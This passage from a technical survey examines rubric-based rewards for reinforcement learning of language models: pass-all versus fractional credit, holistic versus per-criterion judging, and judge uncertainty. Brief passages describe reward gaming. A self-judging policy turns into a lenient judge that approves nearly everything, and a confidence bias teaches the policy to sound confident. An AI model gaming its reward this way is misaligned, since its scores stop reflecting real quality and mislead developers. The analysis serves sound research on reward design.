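Part of this gap may come from two criteria that He and colleagues added to every rubric to stop the model from praising its own answer or breaking off mid-sentence. Failing either one reduces an all-or-nothing reward to zero, whereas it lowers a reward based on the fraction of criteria passed by only a tenth of the maximum in a rubric of ten. He and colleagues also suggest that all-or-nothing reward benefits from matching how the benchmark scores answers.

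That match does not guarantee success. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained driving models directly on a driving score with hard constraints, and these models did worse on that score than models trained with adjustable penalties, similar to the learned penalty $\lambda$ in the previous section.

Two later papers compared all-or-nothing reward with rewarding the fraction of constraints met, using smaller models. Both trained the same three models on HIR-16K, a set of about 16,000 instructions with more than five constraints each. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested them on seven benchmarks, again passing a response only if it met every constraint. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) used four benchmarks and, for three of them, also reports the share of constraints met. The table shows the average lead of all-or-nothing reward over fractional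 reward, in points, using the strictest score for each benchmark.

| Model | Zhang and colleagues | *Rubrics to Tokens* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 | +0.1 |

On the three benchmarks the papers share, the fractional reward won all nine comparisons in the first paper and only two of nine in the second. The papers used different training software and different versions of the judge, and neither reports repeated runs. The largest gap, for Llama in *Rubrics to Tokens*, came from a fractional run that became unstable and dropped sharply in accuracy during training. Some of the other gaps could be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 3.7-point lead on IFBench is about 11 prompts out of 300.

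In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward beat the fractional reward in six of nine comparisons where the metric was the share of constraints met. The fractional reward should have won these if all-or-nothing only taught models to satisfy a strict metric. Which reward works better therefore seems to depend more on details of the training setup than on the metric.

Some developers reward the fraction of criteria met without testing an all-or-nothing reward. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) did so for Qwen3-4B because the fractional reward gives a denser signal. Its rubrics have 10 to 40 criteria, and a model that met each of 40 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all of them only 1.5% of the time. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with the fractional reward on prompts from AdvancedIF. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still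 failed some criteria for content and facts, as one would expect when easy criteria can make up for hard ones.

### Why partial credit can mislead

Programming offers a cleaner test because a program, rather than a judge, checks the answers. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward given only for passing all tests with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They kept everything else fixed and trained on 3,521 problems. The table shows how often one program passed all tests, and how often at least one of 16 did.

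| Model and algorithm | One program: all-or-nothing / share | One of 16: all-or-nothing / share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

RLOO is a similar algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. In the first row, partial credit sped up early learning, but the lead disappeared. In the last column, all-or-nothing reward was 1.7 to 2.3 points better in every row.

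To find out why, Li, Liu and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. An all-or-nothing reward produces no update on these problems, so partial credit should be most useful there. They applied one update with partial credit and found that it hardly raised the likelihood of a known correct solution, because the updates from different programs for the same problem largely cancelled out.

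In one problem, the task was to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries. One program multiplied all the entries together and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct method but passed fewer tests because of a bug. Partial credit made the first program more likely and the second less likely. Based on a language model's classification of the errors, this happened on 57% of the problems: the update reinforced a program with the wrong approach and penalized one that needed only a small repair.

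This argument applies only partly to rubrics. Passing a test is only indirect evidence that a program is correct, and a program can pass many tests without containing any part of the right solution. A criterion such as "warns against aspirin" describes part of the answer, so meeting it is progress. The programming result applies best to rubrics whose criteria depend on one central judgment, such as a diagnosis.

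### Making a pass less rare

Adding a fractional reward gives the policy something to learn from when every answer in a group fails. In such a group, the mixed reward produces the same update as the fractional reward alone, however the two are weighted. The pass-all reward affects the update only when at least one answer passes.

For criteria with graded verdicts, *ScopeIF* (2026) combines full and partial success in another way. If an answer fully meets $m$ of $n$ constraints and its average grade on the others is $\bar g$, it receives

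$$R = \frac{m + \bar g}{n}$$

or 1 if it meets all of them. Suppose one answer fully meets three of five constraints and has grades of 0.1 on the other two. A second meets two and has grades of 0.95 on the other three. A plain average gives them 0.64 and 0.97. The formula gives them 0.62 and 0.59, so no amount of partial credit can outweigh one more fully met constraint. Constraints still compensate for each other, because the formula only counts how many the answer meets.

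**Selecting prompts** avoids wasting samples. At a pass rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain both passing and failing answers, compared with 99% at a pass rate of 50%. *AdaC-GRPO* estimates how often the policy solves each puzzle and postpones those with low rates until the policy has improved. Postponing is better than discarding, which would permanently remove the prompts with the longest rubrics from training.

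**Changing the instruction** can turn a failure into a pass. Zhang and colleagues take an answer that meets only some constraints, delete the unmet ones from the prompt and train on the answer as a success for the easier prompt. Each group has six ordinary answers and two of these replayed ones. For replay, they favor varied answers early in training and answers that met most constraints later. The method beat the fractional reward by 2.4 to 3.6 points on average over the seven benchmarks. But it works only when the prompt states the constraints. The worried parent's question, for example, can't be edited to make an answer that leaves out urgent care correct.

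**Tightening a threshold** starts with a lenient pass mark and raises it during training. With ten independent criteria and a pass rate of 70% on each, a group of eight responses contains no pass in 2% of cases if the mark is eight criteria, 27% if it is nine, and 80% if it is all ten. A developer could raise the mark whenever most groups contain a pass. Little evidence supports such schedules. Li, Liu and colleagues tried a related one, rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 of 768 steps and only a full pass after that. It scored 40.6% with one program per problem and 57.8% when at least one of 16 had to pass, almost the same as all-or-nothing reward from the start. A lenient mark should also apply only to criteria that may compensate for each other, and any critical criteria should sit behind a gate.

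A developer can also require fewer criteria to pass together, as in the conjunctive groups of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### A strict metric and a strict reward

Sparsity is a problem for a training reward but not for a benchmark metric, which doesn't need to give different scores to different answers to the same prompt. A pass rate near zero is a valid result. *HealthCraft* reports both a pass-all rate and the gated reward for the same runs. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 24.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, although both models' average rewards were above 0.5. On multi-step workflows, the pass-all rates were 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for GPT-5.4. A hospital can use these figures to see how rarely the models complete a case without any error.

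Pass-all rates are hard to compare between benchmarks because they depend on how many criteria each rubric has. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it passes 59% of prompts with 5 criteria and 12% of prompts with 20. Splitting one criterion into three can lower the pass-all rate even if the answers don't change, so a report should also give the number of criteria and the share of them met.

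A model judged on meeting every constraint doesn't have to be trained with an all-or-nothing reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with the fractional reward, the share of prompts in the MulDimIF benchmark on which it met every constraint rose from 35.8% to 77.6%. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 76.3%.

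## Is it better to judge each criterion separately or the whole answer at once?

Weighted sums, gates and pass-all rules combine separate verdicts with a formula. A developer can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, and the developer has no formula that shows those weights.

### Separate verdicts, one rating, or a list

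For their weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues have the judge assess each criterion separately. For holistic judgment, which they call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the full list of criteria, then returns a whole number from 1 to 10. A program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. The instructions tell the judge to consider all criteria together and to give lower ratings to answers that violate several of them, but do not explain how to trade one criterion off against another.

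A holistic judge may not be told how important the developer considers each criterion. In the formal definition by Gunjal and colleagues, the judge receives the weights along with the criteria. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on confidence and disagreement in rubric rewards, the holistic judge gets a list of criteria without weights or importance labels and returns only a rating.

In an intermediate approach, the judge gives all the verdicts in one call and a formula weights and combines them. Yu and colleagues store their results this way, as a single record with an entry for every criterion. For criteria that no program can check, the judge gives a reason and a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes training several specialist models and combining them into one medical model. In the last training stage of the specialist for open-ended clinical questions,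 the judge receives the whole rubric along with the policy's answers and several reference answers, shuffled and without their sources. It marks every criterion as met or not met for each answer, and a weighted sum converts the marks into rewards.

Answer 3 to the fever question covers all four desirable points but recommends a cold bath. With separate verdicts or a list, it scores 0.7, and anyone can check why. A holistic judge might give it an 8 for being thorough or a 3 for being dangerous, and the reason would not be clear from the number alone.

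### The main experiment

Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, and either o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The medical models answered 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the science models took GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table gives percentage scores from the paper's first version, with standard deviations over four evaluation runs for GPQA-Diamond.

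| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.2 | 30.3 ± 2.9 |
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 ± 1.0 |
| One rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| Four generic criteria, equal weights | 24.7 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| Weighted sum, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 ± 2.0 |
| Holistic judgment, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
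| Holistic judgment, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

The generic criteria were the same for every prompt: correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical usefulness. They did no better on HealthBench than a rating without any rubric.

In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report its best-known result, a relative improvement of "up to 31%" on HealthBench, along with 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both figures compare the best rubric method with a direct rating that uses no rubric, so they do not measure the advantage of holistic judgment over the weighted sum. In the first version, the corresponding HealthBench gain was 28%, from 24.9 to 31.9, while the gain over the better of the two weighted sums was 2.2 points, or 7%.

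Holistic judgment beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons that used the same rubrics, and that consistency is more persuasive than the size of any one lead. The leads were 5.5 and 2.2 points on HealthBench, and 5.3 and 6.3 points on GPQA-Diamond. But the HealthBench scores have no error bars, and changing only the rubric writer moved the weighted sum by 4.2 points. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the sampling error of a single run is about 3.4 points.

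Part of the lead may come from pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention", because a literal judge would reward the omission under the weighted sum. A holistic judge can treat the omission as a fault because the criterion is labeled "Pitfall". That is useful in practice, but it would not show that the judge weighs sound criteria better than a formula does.

A rubric seems to help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the holistic training on synthetic medical data with four judges, each with and without a rubric. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with the rubric and 22.0% without it. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%, and with Qwen-14B they were nearly equal.

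### Why a holistic judgment can do better

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed, hand-crafted weights can. This is plausible for their weighted sum, which gave the same weight to every "important" criterion in the dataset. But a rubric written for one prompt can also have weights chosen for that prompt. A holistic judge's advantage is more fundamental when the value of a criterion depends on the rest of the answer.

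For example, an answer could tell the parent to seek urgent care in the last line, after 900 words on home remedies. A judge that checks the urgent care criterion separately would mark it as met and award all 5 points. A judge that reads the whole answer can take into account that a frightened parent may never reach the last line. It can also give no credit for a dose without a unit, or disregard a nonsensical criterion about "immulcifiers". A developer could add rules for these cases to the rubric, but would have to think of them first.

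A holistic judge can also stop rewarding additions that no longer improve the answer. The KMed team, at the South Korean company NAVER, compared the two methods in an earlier training stage of its specialist for clinical questions, with 200 steps for each:

| | Weighted sum | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
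| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Desirable criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Training with the weighted sum produced final answers about twice as long as training with holistic judgment did. The KMed team offers a possible explanation. In a weighted sum, meeting another criterion always earns its full weight, so the model is rewarded for adding a paragraph to meet it. A holistic rating stops rising once more detail no longer changes the judge's overall impression. The team chose holistic judgment for this stage and cites similar results from medical and dialogue tasks.

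On the unadjusted scores, the weighted sum did better in this experiment, contrary to the result from Gunjal and colleagues. HealthBench itself adds up separately judged criteria, so one would expect a model trained on such a sum to have an advantage. The pitfall wording may have cancelled that advantage in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also used different policies, judges and rubrics, and the KMed team trained most of its configurations only once. The choice between the two methods here depends on how much one minds long answers. The severe length adjustment partly explains the large drop from 56.2 to 3.8.

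Holistic judgment also does not reliably distinguish padding from valuable content. The KMed policy trained with it left 27% of the desirable criteria unmet, and the overall scores do not show how many of these mattered to the patient.

### What one rating hides

In a weighted sum, a developer can look up how much one criterion counts relative to another. With a holistic rating, this depends only on the judge's behavior and may change from one answer to the next, even within a group that GRPO compares. Writing weights into the prompt does not guarantee that the judge will follow them. In the first version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues state that their ablation of rubric weights used holistic judgment, and removing the weights hardly changed the result. Fan and colleagues found that written weights can also mislead in a sum of graded verdicts, but there a developer can measure the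 imbalance.

A single rating also makes training harder to diagnose. If the policy's answers become more fluent but less safe, the average rating may not change, whereas separate pass rates would show fluency rising and safety falling. The developer also needs separate scores to gate the reward on a critical criterion, normalize criteria separately or reduce the weight of one that the policy has mastered.

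The ten-point scale is also coarse. A holistic judge has only ten ratings and may rarely use the lowest ones, while the seven criteria of the bicarbonate rubric can produce 34 different rewards under their training weights. If the judge gives every answer in a group a 7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### How much a comparison reveals about one criterion

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the information that a holistic judgment loses. Their judge compares answers in pairs instead of rating them, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins within its group. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

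Their argument, which they call informal, concerns a single comparison. Let $\Delta_m$ be the true difference in quality between two answers on criterion $m$. If the judge considers only this criterion, the probability that it prefers the first answer is

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in quality. A holistic judge instead responds to a weighted total of the differences on all $K$ criteria. If criterion $m$ has the weight $\alpha_m$ and the others contribute $Z_m$ in total, the probability is

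$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\left(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\right)$$

Motwani and colleagues then compare the Fisher information in the two results. This quantity measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown value, here $\Delta_m$. For a yes-or-no result with probability $p$, it equals the squared derivative of $p$ with respect to $\Delta_m$, divided by $p(1-p)$. The derivative of the logistic function $\sigma$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so

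$$I_{\text{crit}} = \beta^2\, p_{\text{crit}}(1 - p_{\text{crit}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I_{\text{hol}} = \beta^2 \alpha_m^2\, p_{\text{hol}}(1 - p_{\text{hol}})$$

The weight appears squared because it shrinks the derivative, which the formula squares. If both comparisons are close calls, with probabilities near 0.5, a holistic comparison contains $\alpha_m^2$ times as much information about criterion $m$ as a comparison on that criterion alone. For $K$ equally weighted criteria, this factor is $1/K^2$, so with ten criteria it is one hundredth.

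The result assumes that the holistic judge weighs the criteria linearly, which excludes the interactions that make holistic judgment attractive. It also assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both settings and can ignore everything except criterion $m$ when asked to. The factor changes if one comparison is much easier than the other. If both probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio stays between 0.64 and 1.56 times $\alpha_m^2$. If the difference on a criterion is so obvious that a separate judge would get it right 99.3% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equal, a holistic comparison with ten criteria retains about 35% of the information. However, the calculation favors the holistic judge by treating $Z_m$ as known, when the training algorithm cannot tell which criterion decided the comparison.

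The factor of $1/K^2$ compares one holistic call with one single-criterion call, but judging all the criteria separately takes $K$ calls. If we use $K$ calls either way, the holistic comparisons give $K \cdot 1/K^2 = 1/K$ as much information about each criterion as the separate judgments do.

For the total quality, the disadvantage disappears altogether under the same assumptions. Near 0.5, a separate comparison estimates the difference on its criterion with a variance of at least $4/\beta^2$. The average over $K$ criteria then has a variance of at least

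$$\frac{1}{K^2} \cdot K \cdot \frac{4}{\beta^2} = \frac{4}{K\beta^2}$$

which is also the limit for $K$ independent holistic comparisons. Ordinary GRPO uses only the total reward, so the dilution argument does not show that separate judging gives it a better signal for the same number of calls. It matters more for methods that treat individual criteria differently, as Motwani and colleagues do when they give half of the weight to the newest one. In practice, repeated holistic calls may also make the same mistake every time, which would favor asking different questions.

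The experiments do not isolate this effect. In the nearest comparison, Motwani and colleagues keep the pairwise judging but drop the step-by-step introduction of criteria. The model trained this way won 69.6% of comparisons with the untrained model on their creative-writing benchmark, while the model trained with the full method won 73.9%. Each evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories, so the difference could be noise. If it is real, it could still come from the training schedule.

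Another of their experiments shows a danger of giving a model precise information about only one criterion. They trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. The models kept improving on their chosen criteria, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

### What essay markers show

Teachers have long debated the same choice. In analytic marking, they give an essay separate marks for qualities such as organization and grammar, and in holistic marking they give one mark for the whole.

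A single overall mark can hide large differences in what readers value. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays into nine grades by their own standards. Of the essays, 94% received at least seven of the nine grades. A statistical analysis of the disagreements found five groups of readers, who emphasized ideas, organization, wording, personal style or mechanics. The readers had no rubric, and a shared one should reduce such disagreement.

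Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007) and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they are analytic (scoring each criterion separately), specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training for the markers. This supports judging criteria separately. But in *Rating Scale Impact on EFL Essay Marking* (2007), Khaled Barkaoui had four teachers of English as a foreign language use both analytic and holistic scales, and they agreed more closely when they judged the whole essay at once. Markers can also agree on marks that are wrong, for example when their list of qualities leaves out what makes an essay good.

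Scoring each criterion separately does not guarantee independent judgments. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined how army officers rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He found the correlations between these ratings too high and too even to be credible. The officers seemed to let a general impression of each subordinate influence every rating, an effect Thorndike called a halo.

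A language model that returns all its verdicts in one call could make the same error, because it writes each verdict after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose the error in each graded verdict has a standard deviation of $s$. Averaging ten verdicts reduces this to $0.32s$ if their errors are independent, but only to $0.74s$ if a halo gives them a pairwise correlation of 0.5, which removes much of the benefit of asking ten questions. Separate calls prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same answer each time, and a confident tone could affect all ten verdicts.

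### The cost in judge calls

Judging the whole answer at once takes far fewer calls than judging each criterion separately. For 16 answers to one prompt and a rubric of ten criteria, holistic judgment takes 16 calls, one per answer, while separate judgment takes 160.

| Procedure | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|
| One call per answer and criterion | 160 |
| One call per answer, with a list of verdicts | 16 |
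| One holistic rating per answer | 16 |
| Holistic comparison of every pair | 120 |
| Comparison of every pair on every criterion | 1,200 |

The number of calls overstates some of the differences in computation. Separate calls repeat the prompt and the answer, but software can store the processed text and reuse it. A list of verdicts needs only one call, but the judge has to write more than it would for a single score, particularly if it gives reasons.

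Comparing pairs requires the most judgments because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Motwani and colleagues limit this by sampling eight answers, which gives 28 pairs, or 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are active. For larger groups, they suggest a tournament in which each answer is compared with only some of the others. The extra comparisons seem easier to justify for subjective criteria. Replacing comparisons with absolute scores reduced their win rate in creative writing by 18.2 points, but on HealthBench it reduced the improvement over the untrained model by only 1.2 points. They attribute the smaller drop to HealthBench's criteria being easier to verify.

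Holistic judgment takes less compute, so a developer could improve it by rating each answer several times. The compute needed for ten separate verdicts would allow ten holistic ratings of the same answer, and averaging them would reduce random errors and give finer steps than a ten-point scale. Gunjal and colleagues and the KMed team used only one holistic rating per answer, so neither experiment compares the methods at equal compute.

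### Estimating a holistic judge's weights

A developer who prefers holistic judgment can still estimate what the judge rewards. Psychologists use a method called judgment analysis to study experts who cannot explain how they weigh the evidence. Applied to a rubric, it requires a sample of answers with both a holistic rating and separate verdicts, the latter preferably from separate calls. If $H_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, $v_{ij}$ the verdict on criterion $j$ and $L_i$ the length of the answer, a linear regression finds the coefficients in

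$$H_i = a + \sum_j b_j\, v_{ij} + c\, L_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the rating that the formula cannot explain. The coefficient $b_j$ is the number of rating points that the judge gives for meeting criterion $j$ when the other verdicts and the length stay the same. Suppose the result for the fever rubric is 3.0 for urgent care and 0.5 for the thermometer. The judge then treats urgent care as worth six times as much as the thermometer, whereas the written weights make it worth two and a half times as much. A positive value of $c$ would mean that longer answers receive higher ratings even if they meet no additional criteria.

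The estimates are only as good as the variation in the sample. If the verdicts are uncorrelated, the standard error of $b_j$ is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N p_j (1 - p_j)}}$$

for $N$ answers, a pass rate of $p_j$ and a typical unexplained difference of $s$ rating points. With 200 answers and $s = 1$, the error is 0.14 points at a pass rate of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. It grows further if answers that meet one criterion usually meet another as well. For a rare but important fault, a developer can edit the answers instead, e.g. by deleting only the advice to seek urgent care, and measure how far the rating falls.

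Most training rubrics apply to a single prompt, so collecting 200 answers for each rubric is expensive. A developer can pool data across prompts by replacing the verdicts on individual criteria with the shares of essential, important and optional criteria that each answer meets. This estimates the average weight of each label, but it misses any differences between criteria with the same label.

A linear formula also misses interactions unless the developer adds terms for them. Adding the product of two verdicts, such as those on the dose and its unit, shows whether meeting both criteria raises the rating by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the formula still predicts the ratings poorly, the judge may be using features that the rubric omits, or it may be inconsistent. Having it rate the same answers again helps to distinguish these explanations, because only random errors should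 change between ratings.

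## Should the judge's uncertainty be kept in the reward?

A judge can give different verdicts when it marks the same answer twice. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a graded one shows how close the decision was.

Rounding the judge's probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria. The judge's probabilities of "yes" are 0.55 on all four for one answer, and 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 for another. After rounding, the first answer scores 4 out of 4 and the second scores 2. But if the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of criteria met is 2.2 for the first answer and 2.8 for the second.

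### Three ways to get a graded verdict

**The probability of "yes"** comes from a single token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a judge's prompt can make "Yes" and "No" the only sensible choices. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the difference between the two log-probabilities and convert it into a number between 0 and 1:

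$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "No" has 0.36, the margin $\Delta$ is 0.41 and $p$ is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6.

**The expected rating**, $\sum_r r\,P(r)$, weights each rating by the probability the judge assigns to its token. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the expected rating is 7.4. If the 40% is on a 4 instead, the expected rating is 5.8, although 7 is still the most likely rating.

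**Averaging repeated samples** requires only the judge's text. The developer asks the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and averages the verdicts. This also works with commercial models that do not reveal token probabilities, but the judge has to write a new verdict for each sample.

Token probabilities are much less useful if the judge reasons before it answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the reasoning already settles the verdict, so the verdict token only copies it. A probability of 0.99 then reflects how clearly the reasoning ended, and another run might have ended differently. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that on one benchmark, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings from 0.10 to 0.04, with ratings rescaled to between 0 and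 1. To capture the uncertainty of a judge that reasons, a developer also has to sample the reasoning several times.

Another option is to ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders, and verdicts alone, as rewards for two small Qwen models. Putting the verdict first gave the best result in 12 of 16 settings. The paper suggests that a weak judge's own inaccurate explanation can mislead it. For a criterion that requires calculation, such as whether a dose is safe, reasoning first may still be worth the loss of a usable probability.

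A graded verdict can also express either partial success or the judge's doubt. A rating of 6 out of 10 may mean that the answer partly meets the criterion, whereas a 60% probability of "yes" means that the judge is unsure whether the answer meets it. A weighted sum treats the two alike. The difference matters for a gate, because a clearer criterion or a better judge can resolve doubt but cannot complete a half-finished answer.

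### What repetition removes

If a judge says "yes" with probability $p$, the mean of $J$ independent verdicts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{J}}$$

If an answer passes a criterion 60% of the time, the standard deviation of its score on that criterion is 0.49 with one verdict, 0.22 with the mean of 5 and 0.10 with the mean of 25. With single verdicts, two equally good answers would get different scores on this criterion 48% of the time, and GRPO would train on the difference as if it were real.

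*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) also samples several verdicts per criterion, but then converts the share of "yes" verdicts to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. With 25 samples and a threshold of one half, a criterion with a pass probability of 0.6 scores 1 85% of the time. The result is more stable than a single verdict, but it no longer distinguishes this criterion from one that the answer passes every time.

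Repetition cannot correct a bias that all the samples share. Let $t$ be the correct verdict, 0 or 1. The expected squared error of the mean is

$$(p - t)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{J}$$

and only the second term shrinks with more samples. Suppose an answer fails the criterion, but its confident tone leads the judge to say "yes" 60% of the time. The expected squared error is 0.60 with one verdict and 0.37 with 25, and it can never fall below 0.36. A majority vote makes matters worse, because it raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 60% to 85%.

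A judge bias that raises the scores of all answers in a GRPO group equally is harmless because it cancels in the advantage. A bias towards confident answers raises some scores more than others, so the policy learns to sound confident.

Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as precise as that of

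$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5. Votes from closely related judges add almost nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and at 0.95, 25 votes are worth 1.05.

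Training can also create a shared bias. Dash and colleagues used the policy as its own judge, which removes the need for a separate model. The reward then rises both when the model writes better answers and when it becomes a more lenient judge. Without safeguards, accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They describe such a collapse as ending with a judge that outputs "yes" for nearly every answer and criterion. Repeated samples from that judge would agree almost perfectly.

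### Twenty-five scores per checklist item

The best-known use of averaging is the checklist-feedback method of Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on real user requests, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both the checklist writer and the judge. The method works as follows:

1. Smaller models answer each request with varying quality. The large model lists the ways in which such answers can fail as yes-or-no questions and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. Every checklist also gets one general item against irrelevant text and an unsuitable tone, with a weight of 100.
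2. The policy writes two answers to each request.
3. The judge scores every answer on every item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the mean becomes the item's score.
4. If a program can check an item exactly, its result of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's score.
5. A weighted average of the items gives the answer's total. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and train on them with direct preference optimization.

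The fourth step loses some certainty. If the program finds that an answer lacks a required keyword but the judge gives it 90 points, the item still scores 45.

The table shows results for the instruction-tuned model. The middle row uses the same judge and also averages 25 scores, but each score rates the whole answer without a checklist.

| Training | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
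|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| One overall score, mean of 25 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| Checklist, mean of 25 per item | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |

Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Viswanathan and colleagues also scored the data with 3, 5, 10 and 25 samples, which took 32, 40, 72 and 92 hours respectively on a machine with eight H100 chips. All four versions did about equally well on IFEval and InfoBench. On FollowBench, the versions with fewer than 25 samples improved less consistently and got worse on constraints about content and situation, which are often open to interpretation.

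This ablation has no version with a single score or the most likely score, so it tests how many samples to average but not whether averaging helps. The training method may also make precision less important. Preference optimization uses only which of the two answers scored higher, and the filter in the last step removes many of the close pairs, where noise would most often change the winner. GRPO also uses how far apart the rewards are, and it has no such filter.

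### The mean and the most likely rating

Wang and colleagues provide the direct comparison. They gave four judges pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and checked whether each judge's scores agreed. The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely output in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results on the benchmark RewardBench for two judges that rated each answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning first:

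| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely rating | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of the mean rating | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied on the most likely rating | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference. Llama's ratings tied in 35% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right, so choosing correctly in 69% of those pairs instead of 50% adds 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points, of the 7.1-point gain. The same calculation explains 3.7 of the 4.0 points for GPT-4o. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. Even on a scale from 1 to 99, the most likely rating tied in 20% and 24% of pairs, perhaps because models tend to give a few round numbers.

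Wang and colleagues gained slightly more accuracy by subtracting a measure of how far the ratings spread below the mean, so that an answer lost points if the judge gave some probability to a low rating. Accuracy rose to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. A developer could use the same idea for safety criteria, where a 40% chance of a serious fault deserves more than 40% of the penalty for a confirmed one.

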